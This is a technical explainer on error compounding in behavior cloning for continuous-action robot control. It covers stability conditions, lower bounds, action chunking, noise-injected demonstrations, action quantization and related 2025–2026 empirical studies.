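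The theorem for deterministic experts still holds, but it helps only if the learner can match most actions exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider policies that map a number between 0 and 1 to an action, with a slope of at most 1. From n noiseless examples, a learner can come within about 1/n of such a policy on average. But in the worst case, its action is exactly right with probability zero, no matter how large n is.

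### Errors that fade and errors that grow

Let x be a robot's distance from its intended path and u its action, and suppose that

x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t.

Suppose two runs use the same actions except for one error of 0.01. Their difference is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, so it falls to 0.0035 after ten steps and to less than a millionth after 100. If the error recurs at every step, the difference never exceeds 0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.1, however long the episode is. If the factor is 1.1 instead of 0.9, a single error of 0.01 grows to 138 after 100 steps.

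A system is exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and λ < 1 such that any two runs satisfy

|x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}| ≤ Cλ^t · |x₁ − x′₁| + Σ_k Cλ^(t−k) · |u_k − u′_k|,

where the sum runs over steps 1 to t. The first system has C = 1 and λ = 0.9. It is open-loop stable, because the condition holds for any fixed sequences of actions. The system with 1.1 is not, but an expert that plays u = −0.5x turns it into x_{t+1} = 0.6x_t, so it is closed-loop stable under that expert.

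A policy can also make a stable system unstable. If a copy plays u = 0.3x in the first system, x grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. The copy still matches every recording of an expert that stays exactly at x = 0, because both play u = 0 there. Those recordings don't show how the expert would respond to a deviation.

### Two systems that look the same

Simchowitz and colleagues show that this gap in the recordings can be impossible to fill. Their theorem covers policies whose average action is a smooth function of the state, with slope at most L and curvature at most M. The policies may add random noise if its distribution does not depend on the state. Every system in the theorem is exponentially stable, both in open loop and when controlled by its smooth, deterministic expert.

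Let ε_n = n^(−s/k) be the typical error when learning a function of k variables with s bounded derivatives from n examples. Some learner achieves a total action error of order ε_n on the expert's own trajectories. But for every learner that returns a policy of the kind described, there is a system in the family where its execution error is at least a constant times

min{1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(ML²)}.

The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at H = 100 and 17,000 at H = 200. If s = k, then ε_n = 1/n, so the number of demonstrations must grow by the same factor to keep the bound fixed. The theorem applies however the learner uses the demonstrations, even if it knows the cost function. It requires the dynamics to be unknown, because otherwise the learner could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

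The proof uses two systems with two coordinates, x and y, and two actions, u and v. In one version they are:

| | Next x | Next y | Expert's u | Expert's v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.2x + 0.3y + u | −0.3x + 0.6y + v | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.3x |
| System B | −0.95x + 0.3y + u | 0.6y + v | 0.95x − 0.3y | 0 |

Both systems are stable without any control. Each expert brings x to zero in one step, and y then shrinks by 40% per step. The two experts' demonstrations are identical if they start at x = 0, because x stays there and both experts apply u = −0.3y.

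A smooth copy that matches the recordings applies roughly u = ax − 0.3y near the path, and the recordings don't determine a. In System A, x is then multiplied by 1.2 + a at each step, so a must lie between −2.2 and −0.2 to keep x from growing. In System B, the factor is a − 0.95, so a must lie between −0.05 and 1.95. No value of a satisfies both conditions. With the best compromise, a = −0.125, x grows in magnitude by 7.5% per step in either system, and a deviation of 0.001 becomes 1.4 after 100 steps.

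System A is stable without control because a positive x pushes y down, and y then pulls x back. The expert's −0.3y cancels this pull. That does no harm when the expert is in control, because it also corrects x directly, but the copy learns only the cancellation. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not match the expert's −0.3y, and more data would not reduce that error.

The first deviation comes from a separate region where half of the episodes start. The expert's first action there is given by an unknown curved function and takes it exactly to x = 0. The copy's estimate of that function is off by about ε_n, so the copy lands slightly to one side, where the expert has never been.

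The result is worse if the system is open-loop unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can then grow like 2^H · ε_n, up to a constant ceiling, for any policy a learner could derive from the recordings. This requires the number of state dimensions to grow with log H. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) gives an example from plasma control in which an arbitrarily small cloning error causes exponential instability. Interactive imitation keeps the growth polynomial.

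### Ways around the lower bound

The restrictions on the policy matter when the system is open-loop stable. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional problem, x_{t+1} = ±ρx_t + u_t, where ρ > 1 and the learner does not know the sign. Take ρ = 1.2. Any policy of the form u = kx makes x grow for at least one sign, but several less simple policies succeed:

- A time-dependent policy alternates between −1.2x and 1.2x. One of the two cancels the motion, so x reaches zero within two steps and stays there.
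- A policy with memory works out the sign from the system's first response and then cancels the motion.
- A random policy chooses between −1.2x and 1.2x with equal probability. Each step either removes the deviation or multiplies it by 2.4. For an initial deviation of 0.001, the average deviation, capped at 1, never exceeds about 0.004.
- A non-smooth policy chooses the sign according to the size of x, switching between ever narrower bands around zero. The deviation grows by a factor of at most 5.8 before it disappears.

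The data can also help if the states in the demonstrations are spread smoothly over a region, because the recordings then show how the expert's actions change with the state. In that case, the error of plain behavior cloning grows at most linearly with H, provided that the system is stable under the expert.

In simulations of the stable construction, the execution error of ordinary behavior cloning rose during training while its validation loss fell. Random actions eventually did better than all the learned policies. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, did better than ordinary cloning, especially when they executed several actions at a time.

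### Executing several actions at a time

Action chunking means predicting a block of actions from one observation and executing them all before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that it can remove the exponential growth of errors in open-loop stable systems.

Suppose the real system is x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t, but the learner's model has −0.9 instead of 0.9. If the learner applies u = 0.5x at every step, x is multiplied by −0.4 per step in the model but by 1.4 in the real system, so the deviation grows. If the learner instead uses its model to plan the actions in advance from a starting state x, it chooses 0.5x, −0.2x, 0.08x and so on. These actions soon shrink to almost zero, and the real system's own stability then reduces the deviation.

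| Actions executed per observation | Change in deviation per block | Initial deviation of 0.001 after 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.40 | 10¹¹ |
| 2 | × 1.06 | 0.016 |
| 4 | × 0.90 | 0.00008 |
| 8 | × 0.60 | 0.000002 |

The theorem assumes that the learner's actions come from a policy that stabilises some model, which may be quite different from the real system. If the blocks are long enough, the error over a whole episode is at most a constant times the error on the expert's trajectories, with no factor of H. The block length needed grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system and the policy. Predicting a long block but executing only its first action does not help.

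This result is horizon-free only in a limited sense. Both errors are sums of squared errors over all steps, so they can still grow with H if the error per step stays the same. Chunking prevents early errors from being magnified, but new errors can still occur at every step.

Open-loop stability is essential, because if the real system had a factor of 1.1, the same eight actions would nearly triple the deviation. Robot arms often approximately meet this condition because a built-in controller moves the hand to whatever position the policy specifies. On a difficult simulated task, hanging a tool on a stand, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer blocks greatly improved success with 100 demonstrations, while the length of the predicted block mattered much less.

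### Noise while the expert demonstrates

For systems that are unstable without control, the demonstrations have to change. In the second method that Zhang and colleagues analyse, half of the episodes are ordinary demonstrations. In the other half, the robot adds random noise to each action before executing it but records the action the expert intended. These recordings show how the expert corrects for the noise, whereas the recordings of the noisy expert in the previous section included its mistakes. In the example with two systems, the noise would move x away from zero, and the expert's response would reveal which system it was.

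The theorem requires that the system be stable under the expert and that the system, the expert and the copy all be smooth. If the noise size σ is below a limit set by this smoothness, the error over an episode is at most of order H/σ² times the error on the mixed demonstrations. When large prediction errors are rare enough, H affects only a term of order H/σ⁴ times the square of the demonstration error. If the demonstration error is 1/n, σ = 0.5 and H = 1,000, then, ignoring constants, this term is smaller than 1/n once n exceeds 16,000.

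The ordinary episodes are necessary because noise also shifts the robot's average path. A learner trained only on noisy episodes can have an error of order σ⁴ no matter how much data it gets. The system magnifies noise most in the directions where it would also magnify the copy's errors, so the noise does not need to push the robot equally in all directions.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, adding enough noise improved performance about as much as methods that repeatedly query the expert, such as DAgger. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined performance at high noise levels. Action chunking also failed badly, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the robot's open-loop instability.

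### Rounding actions to a grid

Another approach divides the range of actions into bins and has the learner predict the bin, as a language model predicts a token. The learner can then match the expert's choice of bin exactly, and the log-loss theory applies to the bins. But the robot executes one representative action per bin, and more data cannot remove the resulting rounding error.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, study how the two kinds of error combine, with rewards of up to 1 per step. Let ε_q be the largest rounding error. For a deterministic expert and evenly spaced bins, the imitation gap can be kept to order

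H · (log(|Π|/δ)/n + ε_q)

if the system's deviations are at most proportional to the action errors and the expert's actions change slowly enough with the state. In the system with factor 0.9, repeated errors of ε_q cause a deviation of up to 10ε_q, so the expert's slope has to be below 0.1. Otherwise, the rounding error could change the state enough to change the expert's next action by more than the original error.

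For stochastic experts whose action probabilities vary smoothly with the state, the bound is of order H√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + H²ε_q. With 256 bins between −1 and 1, ε_q is about 0.004, so at H = 100 the second term is about 40 units out of 100. Cao and Xie reduce this term to Hε_q, or 0.4 units, by also learning a transition model. The learner uses the model to simulate an episode from the starting state, then executes the simulated actions without looking at the real states. This is action chunking with a single block, so it again needs an open-loop stable system. The model class must also contain the true transitions, and its size may grow with H.

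The lower bounds are of order H(1/n + ε_q) for deterministic experts and H(√(1/n) + ε_q) for random ones. They apply to learners that choose the rule for each step using only data up to that step. If the total reward is scaled to be at most 1, H disappears from both bounds. The share of the reward lost to rounding then doesn't depend on episode length, at least in systems that meet the conditions of the matching upper bounds.

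How the bins are chosen matters as much as their average error. Many systems learn a set of representative actions from data, and this set may fit common actions well but rare ones badly. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth expert where such a scheme has an average rounding error of order ε_q on the expert's trajectories. Using the scheme still loses a constant share of the total reward, even with unlimited data, because the rounded actions lead to states where the rounding is much worse. Evenly spaced bins avoid this by limiting the rounding error everywhere.

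### Do robots need long blocks?

The theorem on chunking shows one possible benefit of it, but this may not be the main one in practice. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, 2026) trained policies to predict 15 actions from the last two camera frames, then varied how many of those actions were executed before the next prediction. With human demonstrations, success on four simulated tasks was highest at an intermediate number. With demonstrations from automated experts that used only information available to the imitating policy, executing one action at a time worked best.

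When a scripted expert on a furniture assembly task was made to pause, follow hidden plans and repeat alignment movements, the advantage of longer blocks returned. A learned policy whose input is only two frames has no record of how long it has been pausing, so it may wait forever, whereas a long block of actions can carry it past the pause. This is a form of misspecification, because no policy with such a short memory can reproduce the expert.

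Two further tests on the same task addressed compounding errors directly. With only 100 demonstrations, executing four actions at a time was best even for the original scripted expert. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best number of actions to execute at a time changed only slightly. Three rounds of expert corrections on the copy's own failures also changed it little.

Giving the imitator a longer memory mattered more. With 1,000 demonstrations from the altered expert, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. On a real robot that had to shake a single pill out of a bottle, a longer memory and shorter blocks of actions raised success from 75% to 90%. Each setup had only 20 trials, so this difference could be due to chance.

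The theorem concerns the worst case, so these results do not contradict it. They suggest that on these tasks, compounding errors limit performance mainly when data are scarce. The tool-hanging experiment is harder to explain, because longer blocks helped even though the expert used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that 100 demonstrations may have been too few. They also note that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, so keeping only its successes may have made the recorded behavior depend on more than the current state.

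Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, also question the idea that chunking works by reducing the number of decisions. On 90 simulated tasks, policies that chose a new action at every step from an observation several steps old did as well as chunking or better. They find that chunking reduces compounding errors, but that using old observations is often enough to get this benefit. On some tasks, chunking had a further advantage, which they compare to combining the predictions of several policies.

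It is also unclear how often robot tasks are open-loop stable. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added small errors to single actions in 12 simulated manipulation tasks and replayed the remaining actions unchanged. In most states, the change in the resulting deviation was too small or too uncertain to classify as growth or decay. In the rest, the deviation grew more often than it shrank. For one pick-and-place task, the median growth rate was 0.009 per step, or about 24% over the 24 steps measured. For tool hanging, the rate was at least 0.02, so open-loop stability may not explain why longer blocks helped there. A built-in controller may stabilise the robot's hand without stabilising the objects it touches.

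### Why Walker2d stayed flat

The imitation gap of behavior cloning hardly changed as H rose from 50 to 500 in Walker2d, which has six continuous actions. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which concern the hardest system in a family. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a system is exponentially stable under the copy itself, the execution error is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − λ) times the action error on the expert's trajectories. With C = L = 1 and λ = 0.9, the factor is 30 for every H.

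The reward scale then keeps the gap constant. Foster and colleagues normalised the rewards so that the expert's average total did not grow with H. In the system with factor 0.9, the deviation stays below 0.1 when the action error is 0.01 at every step. If each unit of deviation reduces the reward by 1/H per step, the total loss stays below 0.1 for any episode length.

Foster and colleagues also chose Walker2d because longer episodes do not make the task harder. The robot repeats similar movements, so the demonstrations may cover the states around its usual path well enough to show how the expert corrects small deviations. If the errors had kept growing, the growth would probably have been visible. Even at 1% per step, deviations would be 88 times as large after another 450 steps, unless they had already reached a ceiling in the shortest episodes.

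The flat curve therefore suggests that the copies recovered from their errors, but the experiment did not measure recovery. Adding small errors to a trained copy's actions, as Goyal did for manipulation, would show directly whether the deviations shrink. The same test on HalfCheetah could show whether ordinary copies there fail to recover, which would explain why noisy demonstrations helped so much.
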